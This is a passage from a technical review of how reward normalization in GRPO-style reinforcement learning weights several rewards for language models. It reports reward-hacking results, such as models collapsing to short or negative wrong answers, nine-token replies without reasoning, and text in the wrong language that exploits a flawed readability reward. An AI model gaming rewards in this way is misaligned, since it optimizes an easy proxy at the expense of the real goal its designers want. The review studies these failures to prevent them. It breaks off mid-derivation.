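GRPO failed more severely on translation into Chinese. The readability reward, TRank, has no fixed 0-to-1 range, and for most genres the Llama model's TRank scores vary 11 to 24 times as much as its BLEURT scores. After GRPO training, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO training. The judge preferred GRPO's outputs to the untrained model's 33.2% of the time, and preferred MO-GRPO's outputs to the untrained model's 71.7% of the time.

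Ichihara and colleagues then fixed the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language. The share of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge's preference rates became 71.5% and 74.0%. Most of the original gap therefore depended on a flaw in the readability reward, since fixing it removed nearly all the damage without any change to the normalization. The reward's wide spread had made exploiting that flaw more rewarding.

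Another test separates the effect of normalization from the choice of coefficients. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept those values fixed throughout training. Dividing a reward by a fixed number is the same as changing its coefficient. Neither this version nor MO-GRPO sacrificed accuracy for readability, although MO-GRPO did slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than standardizing within each group. They also warn that fixed values can suit some genres badly, since the scores' means and spreads differ between news, fiction and speech.

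Larger groups made the imbalance worse. As the group size rose from 2 to 6, GRPO's readability score for Sarashina rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. More samples give a better estimate of which responses have the highest total, so the policy optimizes the unbalanced total more effectively. The trade-off did not appear in a test with the larger Qwen2.5-7B, where GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left accuracy at 0.68.

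Dr. GRPO should follow readability as closely as GRPO does, yet it moved the Japanese scores much less, possibly because its updates were smaller. Readability scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so without dividing by it the advantages are several times smaller, while the KL penalty stays the same. TRank scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so skipping the division hardly changes the advantages. In the TRank test, Dr. GRPO produced as much non-Chinese text as GRPO, at 70.7%.

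Balancing the rewards better can also leave both scores almost unchanged. In an instruction-following test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long responses with a reward for matching the length of a reference text. For Qwen, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting values. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the original model as the right result when two rewards conflict. A designer who cared more about the reward model's score would prefer GRPO's result, and equal weights after standardization would not reflect that priority.

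### When a small bonus takes over

A designer might give 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.01 for a short one, expecting the bonus only to break ties. Suppose two of four responses are correct, and one correct and one incorrect response are short. The totals are 1, 1.01, 0 and 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.50, and the advantages are 0.99, 1.01, −1.01 and −0.99. The bonus has an effective weight of 0.01, as intended.

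On an easier prompt, all four responses are correct and the length bonuses are 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.01. The standard deviation of the totals is now 0.005, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, as large as in a group with two correct answers, two wrong ones and no bonus. Because only the bonus varies among the four correct responses, σ_S equals the bonus's λσ, so its coefficient cancels out and its effective weight is 1.

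Making the bonus smaller doesn't help until it approaches the constant that prevents division by zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁴, a bonus of 0.01 produces advantages of ±0.98, 0.001 produces ±0.83, and 0.0001 still produces ±0.33.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EFRame*, describe the problem in groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. It can do more harm when all the answers are wrong, because the policy learns to give short wrong answers. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time gets every answer wrong in 43% of groups of eight. The researchers therefore used a single right-or-wrong reward wherever they could. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) calculates that rewards which barely differ within a group can still produce a large update after normalization.

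A graded reward can have this problem without any bonus. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a recommender's reward was the fraction of people who had named a suggested item. When only one list in a group matched anything, it received the same advantage whether 1 person in 40 or all 40 had named the matched item. One run with this reward diverged, but a run on another model, with length control, trained normally, and the paper calls the amplification a worst case. A single right-or-wrong reward is safer because its standard deviation in a group of eight is between 0.33 and 0.50 unless all the responses get the same score.

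### Evidence that small terms take over

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested very small length terms by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. A correct answer earned 1 point plus a length bonus of up to 0.3, and a wrong answer received a length penalty of varying size. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 88.8% before training to 65.8%, and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. Runs with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.10 also collapsed.

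Their explanation is that the penalty's coefficient cancels in groups with no correct answers. They also argue that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge, but a standardized value in a group of G cannot exceed √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for their groups of 16. Only the advantage per token of difference in length grows without limit.

The experiment supports the explanation only weakly. Of two runs with no length term on wrong answers, one kept 84.4% accuracy and the other collapsed to 59.6%. The reward formula as printed also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, but the explanation assumes shorter ones do better. If the code matched the formula, the cancelled coefficient would not explain why responses became shorter.

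Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, compared more methods by training two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems with a correctness reward and a second, easier reward. The second reward was for responses under 200 tokens in one setting and for negative final answers in the other. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative correct answer. With coefficients of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the second reward, the models solved the following shares of test problems in at least one of four attempts.

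| Model and second reward | Correctness only | 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, short response | 0.481 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 0.481 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-4B, short response | 0.634 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 0.634 | 0.616 |

The second reward came to dominate in three of the four settings. When the larger model trained on the length reward, it ended up giving nine-token answers with no reasoning. In a further test with the smaller model, Li and colleagues varied the coefficient on negative answers from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower values delayed the shift, but every run ended with almost 100% negative answers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the same effect as in the bonus example: standardization removes the small coefficient in groups with no correct answers.

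The division cannot be the whole explanation, because Dr. GRPO and MO-GRPO also collapsed in all four settings when the two rewards had equal coefficients. Li and colleagues prove for a simplified model that an easy reward can dominate training under any rule that treats both rewards alike. A short response is much easier to produce than a correct one, so the policy finds short responses first and then samples them increasingly often. They did not report a run of Dr. GRPO with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, which would show whether a small coefficient protects correctness without the division.

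Their own remedy changes how the rewards combine by giving credit for the second reward only when the answer is correct. Every response in a group of wrong answers then scores zero, so normalization has no difference to magnify. With the length reward added this way, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of the problems and wrote responses 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone. The rule works for a bonus that matters only after the main goal is met, but it doesn't suit two equally important goals.

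### Multipliers that adjust during training

Fixed coefficients require the designer to guess the right trade-off in advance. Girgis and colleagues instead let the designer set a target, such as breaking a rule in at most 1% of attempts. Their method, Constrained GRPO, uses a Lagrangian, which subtracts each constraint's cost from the reward after multiplying it by a learned multiplier:

S = λ_R R − Σ λₖCₖ

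Here Cₖ is 1 if a response breaks rule k and 0 otherwise. The training code raises a rule's multiplier while violations exceed the target and lowers it once they fall below. The multipliers, including the one on the main reward, always add up to 1.

With sum-then-normalize, changing one multiplier also changes σ_S, which divides every term. Suppose a reward and two costs are uncorrelated, have standard deviations of 1 and start with multipliers of 1 (ignoring the rule that the multipliers add up to 1). Each has an effective weight of 1/√3, or 0.58. Tripling the first cost's multiplier raises σ_S from √3 to √11. As a result, the first cost's effective weight rises only to 0.90, and the other two weights fall to 0.30. With normalize-then-sum, the weights would be 3, 1 and 1.

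Girgis and colleagues derive the general effect. Let g be the update and Nₖ the direction that makes violations of rule k more likely. Raising λₖ slightly, with the other multipliers fixed, changes the update at the rate

−Nₖ / σ_S + g · Cov(S, Cₖ) / σ_S²

The first term discourages violations, as intended. The second term comes from the shared divisor and rescales the whole update. Violations lower the total, so the covariance is usually negative, which makes the second term shrink the update.

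This coupling doesn't change the relative weights of the other terms within a single group, where the weights in the example are in the ratio 3 to 1 to 1 under both orders. The authors say that it does change them, which can be true across a batch. Raising the first cost's multiplier increases the divisor only in groups where that cost varies, so the other terms lose influence in those groups and keep it elsewhere.

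Girgis and colleagues first tested both orders in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal. The agent had to avoid lava, which covered a fifth of the squares, and keep its battery charged. The targets allowed violations in 1% of cases. With sum-then-normalize, violations fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger and noisier than the multipliers, and at one point the ranking of the goal and the lava penalty reversed. With normalize-then-sum, violations rose towards the permitted rate and training was more stable across five seeds.

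A run with almost no violations satisfies the target, so the case against sum-then-normalize depends on what the agent gave up. In a separate test with fixed weights, agents trained with sum-then-normalize reached the goal less often. A lava weight of 0.01 was enough to reduce lava visits almost to the minimum, so higher weights could reduce them only slightly further. The small-bonus arithmetic may explain this. If all the agents in a group reach the goal, or all fail, only the lava penalty varies (leaving the battery aside), and normalization cancels its multiplier.

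The two larger tests used NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In the driving test, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model had to make progress while avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. Stage 1 used real scenes, and stage 2 used synthetic scenes in which the car had to correct its course. In the mathematics test, the main reward was for short answers, and the constraints were correctness, formatting and whole-number answers. The comparison method, PPO-Lagrangian, also learns its multipliers but uses a second trained network to estimate advantages instead of comparing responses within a group.

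| Method | Driving score, stage 1 | Driving score, stage 2 | Correct answers, 1.5B model | Correct answers, 3B model | Correct answers, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, sum-then-normalize | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.640 | 0.751 | 0.731 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalize-then-sum | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.712 | 0.802 | 0.887 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.604 | 0.642 | 0.891 |

Normalize-then-sum did better in every column, and the largest gap was for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With sum-then-normalize, that model's answers averaged 120 tokens, compared with 257 for the other order, so training had traded correctness for brevity. PPO-Lagrangian did best on stage 2 of the driving test and, by a very small margin, on correctness with the largest model.

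The driving runs show the link between multipliers and behaviour most directly. With sum-then-normalize, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum of 1, yet the model never reached the 99% target in training and its progress along the route kept increasing. With normalize-then-sum, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell along with its multiplier. On the stage 1 test, the sum-then-normalize model stayed on the road in 88.7% of scenes, compared with 92.8% for the normalize-then-sum model.

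Fixed weights showed a similar pattern. Girgis and colleagues compared equal weights with a set that put 0.8 on staying on the road, the original model's weakest point. Switching from equal weights to this set raised the stage 1 score from 0.445 to 0.463 with sum-then-normalize and from 0.490 to 0.623 with normalize-then-sum. All four scores were below the model's score of 0.651 before reinforcement learning, so neither order made up for a poor set of weights.

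Girgis and colleagues claim that the multipliers control behaviour more reliably in standardized units, not that normalize-then-sum preserves the original Lagrangian objective. Dividing each cost by its own standard deviation changes how much reward the policy will give up to avoid one violation, and that rate varies from group to group. This may be acceptable when the designer has specified a violation rate, because the multipliers keep adjusting until the policy meets it. If the designer has instead specified an exchange rate in raw points, no such feedback corrects the change.

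## Normalizing each reward before adding

MO-GRPO and Constrained GRPO standardize each reward within the group and then add the results. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which NVIDIA introduced in January 2026, does the same and then rescales the whole batch. Several later methods build on GDPO. Critics argue that normalizing before adding replaces the designer's trade-off with a different one.

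### The three steps

GDPO first standardizes each reward within the group, which gives response i a value zᵢₖ on reward k. It then multiplies these values by the designer's coefficients and adds them:

Aᵢ = Σ wₖzᵢₖ

Finally, it subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation. The mean is already zero because standardized values sum to zero within every group, so this step only divides every advantage by the same number and does not change the balance between rewards.

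The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, since the sum of K uncorrelated standardized rewards has a standard deviation of √K. *GDPO* reports that runs without this step occasionally failed to converge. The step also enlarges the advantages when rewards differ within only a few groups. With a single reward that varies within only 4% of groups, the batch standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages in those groups become five times as large.

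### Ties and rare successes

The case for GDPO starts with an example of two responses scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. On one prompt the responses total 0 and 1, and on another they total 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 on both prompts. (These values use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. The population formula would give −1 and 1.) Before the batch step, GDPO also gives −0.71 and 0.71 on the first prompt, but it gives −1.41 and 1.41 on the second because the better response there passes both tests.

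This example concerns how much each prompt counts, not how the rewards trade off. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives the two prompts different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. The trade-off changes in the following larger group, where four responses earn three rewards with equal coefficients, and standard deviations use the population formula.

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
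|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 |

GRPO learns nothing from this group, whereas GDPO slightly favours A and B because their successes are rarer. If a fraction p of the responses earn a reward, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a success scores

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

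and a failure scores −√(p/(1 − p)). One success in four scores 1.73, while two in four score 1 each. Rare failures get the same treatment: when nine responses in ten succeed, a success scores 0.33 and a failure scores −3.

Whether GDPO should break this tie depends on what the designer meant by the coefficients. If the designer wanted to trade the rewards point for point, the four responses are equally good by that standard, and GRPO scores them equally. Ye and colleagues prove that, with the other responses held fixed, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on the total of its rewards, and they treat this as a defect. *GDPO* similarly counts how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce and finds that GDPO produces far more. The count is weak evidence, since adding random numbers to the advantages would raise it too. Only experiments can show whether the extra distinctions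 are useful.

### Tool calling, mathematics and code

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5 models learned to choose software tools and fill in their arguments. They received a format reward of 0 or 1 for the layout of their responses and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 for how well their tool calls matched reference answers. Training lasted 100 steps with four responses per prompt, and the results are averages over five runs.

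| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so adding the raw rewards tends to give format a low effective weight when each reward is measured in standard deviations. GDPO removes this imbalance by normalizing each reward before adding them.

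The 0% is harder to explain, because GRPO with and without the division gives the two rewards the same relative weights on any one prompt. The cause may be prompts where all the responses tie on correctness and differ only in format. GRPO's division scales those format differences up to the size of the differences on other prompts. Without it, they stay small compared with the differences on prompts where correctness varies by several points. If so, the same effect that lets a 0.01 bonus dominate a group preserved the format reward's influence in this task.

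The mathematics experiment used two rewards with the same range. A correct answer earned 1, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens also earned 1. Three models trained for 500 steps with 16 responses per prompt. The averages below cover five benchmarks. The hardest is AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | Responses over the limit |
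|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 51.7% | 29.8% | 63.1% |
| | GRPO | 51.8% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| | GDPO | 55.0% | 29.4% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | None | 68.0% | 55.4% | 54.2% |
| | GRPO | 68.3% | 50.2% | 0.9% |
| | GDPO | 68.8% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 71.8% | 63.7% | 33.4% |
| | GRPO | 70.6% | 54.6% | 1.2% |
| | GDPO | 70.9% | 56.9% | 0.3% |

GDPO's lead in average accuracy is about three points on the smallest model and half a point or less on the other two. The lead is larger on AIME, where both methods did worse than the untrained model. On the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but it recovered further under GDPO, and under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

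For code, *GDPO* trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the share of tests passed and a length reward. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model passed 63.4% of tests with GDPO and 60.9% with GRPO. When a third reward was added for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed nearly the same share of tests (62.0% and 61.9%), but GDPO had fewer overlong responses (12.1% against 15.5%) and fewer programs with errors (12.8% against 14.2%).

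### Changing a weight, and paying a reward conditionally

Standardizing each reward separately is supposed to make the coefficients reflect each reward's actual relative influence. *GDPO* tested this on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by holding the correctness weight at 1 and lowering the length weight. It then repeated the sweep with a conditioned length reward, which a response earns only if its answer is also correct. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by the share of responses over the length limit.

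| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3% / 0.9% | 68.8% / 0.2% | 68.3% / 10.7% | 70.4% / 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8% / 1.0% | 68.7% / 0.5% | 70.0% / 14.6% | 70.4% / 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% / 0.9% | 68.6% / 0.5% | 70.4% / 17.1% | 70.8% / 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8% / 2.1% | 69.3% / 1.6% | 70.6% / 20.2% | 71.2% / 13.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, halving the weight made almost no difference under either method. Even with a weight of 0.25, only about 2% of responses were over the limit, compared with 54.2% before training. The paper attributes this to length being a much easier goal, which the model satisfies first whatever the weights. The weight sets how strongly each training step favors short responses. It has less effect on how short they eventually become, because when the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, the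 correctness reward does not counter the pressure to shorten them.

GDPO keeps a small coefficient small in groups where only the length reward varies. The advantages in such a group are the coefficient wₖ times a standardized value, and the batch step divides them by the same number as in every other group. Under GRPO the coefficient would cancel. GDPO preserves the coefficient only if the designer applies it after standardizing. If the reward function instead gives a bonus of 0.01 points, the first standardization removes that scale, and the bonus then counts as much as correctness on every prompt where both vary.

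Conditioning the length reward on correctness changed behaviour far more than changing the weights did. The model could no longer get reward for a short wrong answer, and lowering the length reward's weight then steadily made it keep less strictly to the length limit. On AIME, the model trained with GDPO and the conditioned reward at full weight solved 57.7% of problems, up from 53.1% with the ordinary length reward, and exceeded the limit in 12.3% of responses. Li and colleagues used the same remedy. Ye and colleagues reverse the condition for image captions, giving the reward for good writing only if the caption's length is within a set range relative to a reference caption.

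The conditioned sweep also helps show whether GDPO's advantage comes from better normalization or a lucky choice of coefficients. At each of the four weights, GDPO is more accurate than GRPO and its outputs are shorter. Below full weight, however, the accuracy gaps are only 0.4 to 0.6 points, which one unlucky training run could produce.

### The argument that GDPO distorts the weights

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*. They train a controller for a heavy-duty hybrid vehicle to balance six objectives, including reducing fuel use, battery wear and two kinds of emission. The controller takes the desired weights as an input, so one trained policy can serve both drivers who care about fuel and drivers who care about emissions. The weights therefore have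 to mean the same thing throughout training.

Their proof is short. Let sᵢ be the spread of objective i within the group. Dividing each objective by its spread before weighting gives

Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − mean(rᵢ)) / sᵢ

This is a positive multiple of the same expression with no divisors and with new weights

w̃ᵢ = (wᵢ/sᵢ) / Σⱼ(wⱼ/sⱼ)

The policy therefore trains on w̃ instead of w. With equal weights and spreads of 1 and 5, the new weights are proportional to 0.5 and 0.1, or about 0.83 and 0.17 when rescaled to sum to 1. They equal the intended weights only if all the objectives with nonzero weight have the same spread. Otherwise, each can be off by a factor of up to the largest spread divided by the smallest. If every spread is different, the only preferences left unchanged are those that put all the weight on one objective. The spreads also change as the policy learns, so the distortion changes during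 training.

Rownak and colleagues tested the effect of the order by retraining their system with normalization applied before the weights. The battery was supposed to finish each trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. In the retrained system, it finished up to 0.3 points above that range, and the results varied little with the requested preferences. These results fit the algebra, but they come from a single run, and the change also altered how strongly the costs opposed the battery constraint.

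### Two readings of the same algebra

This proof is consistent with the theorem of Girgis and colleagues, who found that adding first gives each standardized reward an effective weight proportional to wₖσₖ. The two results convert between the same units in opposite directions. With equal coefficients and spreads of 1 and 5, the weights are as follows:

| Order | Weights per raw point | Weights per standard deviation |
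|---|---|---|
| Sum-then-normalize | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.17 and 0.83 |
| Normalize-then-sum | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Rownak and colleagues acknowledge that "each placement preserves one object and distorts the other." Adding the rewards before standardizing preserves the exchange rate in points, while standardizing each reward first preserves the influence of a typical difference. Neither order preserves both unless the rewards have equal spreads.

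Adding first therefore suits the vehicle costs, because the designers had already put them on a common scale by dividing each one by a fixed reference value for the machine. Standardizing first is a reasonable default when the scales are arbitrary and the designer has no particular trade-off between the rewards in mind, as when a format check worth one point is combined with a correctness score that spans six points.

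Dividing each reward by its standard deviation within the group changes its weight even when the reward is pass-or-fail. In a group of 16 responses of which eight break a safety rule, the standardized gap between keeping the rule and breaking it is 2. If only one response breaks the rule, the gap is 4.1, so the policy will give up about twice as much of another standardized reward to avoid a violation. Some designers would welcome this increase as violations become rarer, but it is a side effect of the normalization. Fixed divisors, like those Ichihara and colleagues tested, would keep the trade-off constant.

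### Rewards that vary on only a few prompts

GDPO's weights are equal only within groups where both rewards vary. Over a batch, a reward that rarely differs between responses supplies much less signal, as Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, prove. They call a group active for a reward if its responses receive different scores on that reward, and they add up the reward's squared standardized values over the batch to get its "advantage energy". In an active group of G responses, the squared deviations from the mean add up to (G − 1)σ² under the sample formula, so dividing by σ² leaves exactly G − 1. An inactive group contributes nothing. A batch of B prompts therefore gives reward k an energy of

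Eₖ = Bπₖ(G − 1)

where πₖ is the share of groups in which the reward is active.

For a pass-or-fail reward that each response earns independently with probability p, a group of G responses is active with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With groups of four, 88% of groups are active for a reward that half the responses earn, and 4% are active for one that 99% earn. With equal coefficients, the first reward has 22 times the energy of the second. These figures assume the same success rate on every prompt. A reward that the model always earns on half the prompts and never earns on the rest has an average success rate of 50% but no active groups.

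Larger groups are more likely to contain responses that score differently. Zheng and colleagues varied the group size from 4 to 32 in the tool-calling task while keeping 2,048 responses per step. Models trained with GDPO learned the format slowly and inconsistently with small groups but reliably with groups of 16 and 32, even though each step then covered fewer prompts.

DARA (Density-Aware Reward Aggregation) multiplies each standardized reward by √(π_max/πₖ), where π_max is the share for the most active reward. Energy grows with the square of the multiplier, so this equalizes the energies until the multiplier reaches a cap, which was 5 in the mathematics runs. The DARA-Sym variant multiplies both positive and negative advantages, while DARA-Asym multiplies only the positive ones so that a correct but overlong response doesn't receive a much larger penalty.

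In tool calling with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. In mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model kept 99% of its training responses within the length limit after 50 steps with DARA-Sym and 142 with GDPO. At step 50, DARA-Sym left 1.1% of that model's test responses over the limit, compared with 6.8% for GDPO, but the extra pressure on length reduced accuracy to 56.0%, compared with 57.5% for GDPO. DARA-Asym put less pressure on length, leaving 3.7% of responses over the limit with an accuracy of 58.3%.

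A larger fixed weight on length could produce the same speed, so Zheng and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B with the length multiplier held at 5. The fixed multiplier produced fewer overlong responses than DARA-Asym (3.1% versus 4.2%) but lower accuracy (46.8% versus 48.0%). For the symmetric variant, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and barely changed length. An adaptive multiplier therefore seems to do somewhat better than a constant one, though a test of only one constant is limited evidence.

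Equal energy is also a debatable target. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how the responses' gradients vary together, a reward's energy determines the random fluctuation in its gradient, but energy doesn't determine the average push towards the goal. DARA also treats inactive rewards the same way whether the model almost always earns them or almost never does.

### Rules that weight rewards by their statistics

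Three other methods also recompute the weights during training, and they respond differently to those two cases.

DVAO multiplies each standardized reward by wₖσₖ/Σwₗσₗ, where σₖ is its standard deviation in the group. *DVAO* presents this as giving more weight to rewards with a stronger signal. But GDPO's first step has just divided the reward by σₖ, so the two factors cancel:

Aᵢ = Σ wₖ(rᵢₖ − mean(rₖ)) / Σ wₗσₗ

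This is the ordinary weighted sum of raw rewards with a different divisor, so the weights again set how many points of one reward offset a point of another, which they don't do in GDPO. DVAO's divisor, the weighted sum of the standard deviations, is never smaller than GRPO's, so its advantages are never larger in magnitude. The divisors differ most when rewards conflict, because GRPO's then shrinks and DVAO's doesn't. If only a small bonus varies in a group, however, its coefficient appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, as in GRPO.

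*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, its standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, this equals √((1 − p)/p), so SAW gives more weight to goals the model seldom achieves. The coefficient doesn't depend on a reward's scale but does depend on its zero point. A correctness score from −3 to 3 needs an offset to make its mean positive, and the choice of offset affects the score's weight.

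Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, weight each reward by its remaining room for improvement. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each reward's coefficient by (1 − sₖ)^γ, where sₖ is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the effect. This can reverse the sign of a response's advantage. For example, a response might score 1 standard deviation above average on format, which is 90% saturated, and 0.5 below average on correctness, which is 50% saturated. GDPO would give this response a positive advantage, but SA-MRPO gives it a negative one once γ exceeds ln 2 / ln 5, about 0.43.

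The table below compares the rules for a pass-or-fail reward in groups of 16. Each figure is the multiplier on the standardized reward, relative to a reward that half the responses earn. (For DARA, the calculation assumes the same success rate on every prompt.)

| Method | 1 in 16 earn the reward | 15 in 16 earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DVAO | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| SAW | 3.87 | 0.26 |
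| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 1.60 | 0.21 |
| DARA | 1.25 | 1.25 |

SAW's multiplier is eight times DVAO's for a goal the model rarely achieves. For a goal it has nearly mastered, DARA raises the weight while the other three adaptive rules cut it by half or more. Cutting the weight is a mistake if the remaining failures are rare but serious safety violations, while raising it is a mistake if they are quirks in a judge's scoring. The reward's mean and spread don't show which kind of failure remains, so a designer who picks one of these rules is still making a judgement about priorities.

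### When standardizing magnifies noise

He and colleagues give an example of the second problem with four responses. All four do well on the first reward, where the judge's scores differ only by noise. One response scores 0.05 below average, another scores 0.05 above and two are exactly average. Only the response with the lowest first score succeeds on the second reward. Standardizing turns the noise of ±0.05 into ±1.41, nearly as large as the 1.73 that response gets for its real success. Its rewards sum to 0.32, while those of the response with the highest first score sum to 0.84, so training favours the wrong response.

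This danger mainly affects continuous scores, because a pass-or-fail check can be wrong but cannot produce a difference of 0.05. SAW gives the noisy reward less weight because the reward's spread is tiny compared with its mean. Setting a minimum for the divisor, as Rownak and colleagues do, is simpler and keeps very small differences small. SA-MRPO offers less protection if noise also lowers the average score, because the reward then appears to have room for improvement that training can't achieve. Wang and colleagues report that their method is sensitive to corrupted rewards.

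The gains from adaptive weights vary. On tool calling, adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model. In a mathematics test with two or three seeds per trained method, SA-MRPO averaged 49.9%, SAW 47.4%, GDPO 42.6% and DVAO 40.0%. But responses from models trained with SA-MRPO and SAW were about 855 tokens long, compared with about 500 for the other two, so part of their lead came from enforcing the length goal less strictly.

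### GDPO against GRPO in other experiments

These papers use GDPO as a baseline, so they also rerun its comparison with adding the rewards first. The figures below are average accuracies for the two orders. Accuracies are not comparable between rows because the benchmarks and training settings differ.

| Source | Task | Models | Sum-then-normalize | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPO* | Tool calling | 1.5B, 3B | 30.2%, 39.2% | 32.8%, 40.9% |
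| Zheng and colleagues | Tool calling | 1.5B, 3B | 48.5%, 52.6% | 50.4%, 53.7% |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling | 1.5B, 3B | 32.6%, 36.3% | 33.8%, 35.6% |
| *DVAO* | Tool calling | 3B, 7B | 51.0%, 58.4% | 52.7%, 60.1% |
| *GDPO* | Mathematics | 1.5B, 4B, 7B | 51.8%, 70.6%, 68.3% | 55.0%, 70.9%, 68.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mathematics | 1.5B, 4B, 7B | 45.5%, 62.1%, 58.3% | 44.1%, 60.8%, 57.5% |
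| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 7B | 33.2% | 42.6% |
| *DVAO* | Mathematics | 4B, 8B | 39.0%, 46.3% | 13.4%, 14.7% |

GDPO does better in seven of the eight tool-calling comparisons but only four of the nine in mathematics. Reward scales may explain the difference. In tool calling, one reward has six times the range of the other, so normalizing before adding rather than after changes the weights a great deal. In mathematics, both rewards run from 0 to 1, so the two orders give more similar weights and other features of the training run can decide the result.

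Zheng and colleagues found the clearest benefit of GDPO in the format scores for tool calling, which rose from 81.0% to 97.1% for the smaller model and from 88.8% to 96.6% for the larger one. In their mathematics runs, GRPO had higher accuracy at step 50 on all three models and more responses that were both correct and within the length limit, while GDPO had fewer overlong responses. At step 100, GRPO still led by about a point in accuracy on the 4-billion-parameter model. In NVIDIA's 500-step runs, correctness fell early and recovered later, so the shorter runs may have ended before GDPO's advantage could appear.

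The collapse in the last row probably has a different cause. Both models finished below their untrained accuracies of 25.8% and 33.3%, while keeping at least 97.8% of responses within the length limit. *DVAO* tested a version that standardizes each reward separately but omits GDPO's batch step, and it scored 38.8% and 45.4%, close to the results of adding first. Standardizing before adding therefore didn't cause the collapse by itself. The batch step is the obvious candidate, although NVIDIA added it to make training more stable.

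## Dividing by the spread of rewards on each prompt

Developers also combine goals by mixing prompts. One training batch might contain dangerous requests scored for safety, mathematics problems scored for correctness and writing tasks scored for format. Each response gets a single reward, and developers set each goal's nominal weight by choosing how many prompts of each kind to include. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, as GRPO does, changes how much each prompt counts and therefore how much each goal counts.

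### How the success rate sets the size of an update

Suppose the policy passes a pass-or-fail check on a prompt with probability p, so the reward has a standard deviation of σ = √(p(1 − p)). Let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the responses that pass and s₋ the average over those that fail. After the code subtracts the mean, a pass is worth 1 − p and a failure −p. A large group contains a share p of passes and 1 − p of failures, so the average update is

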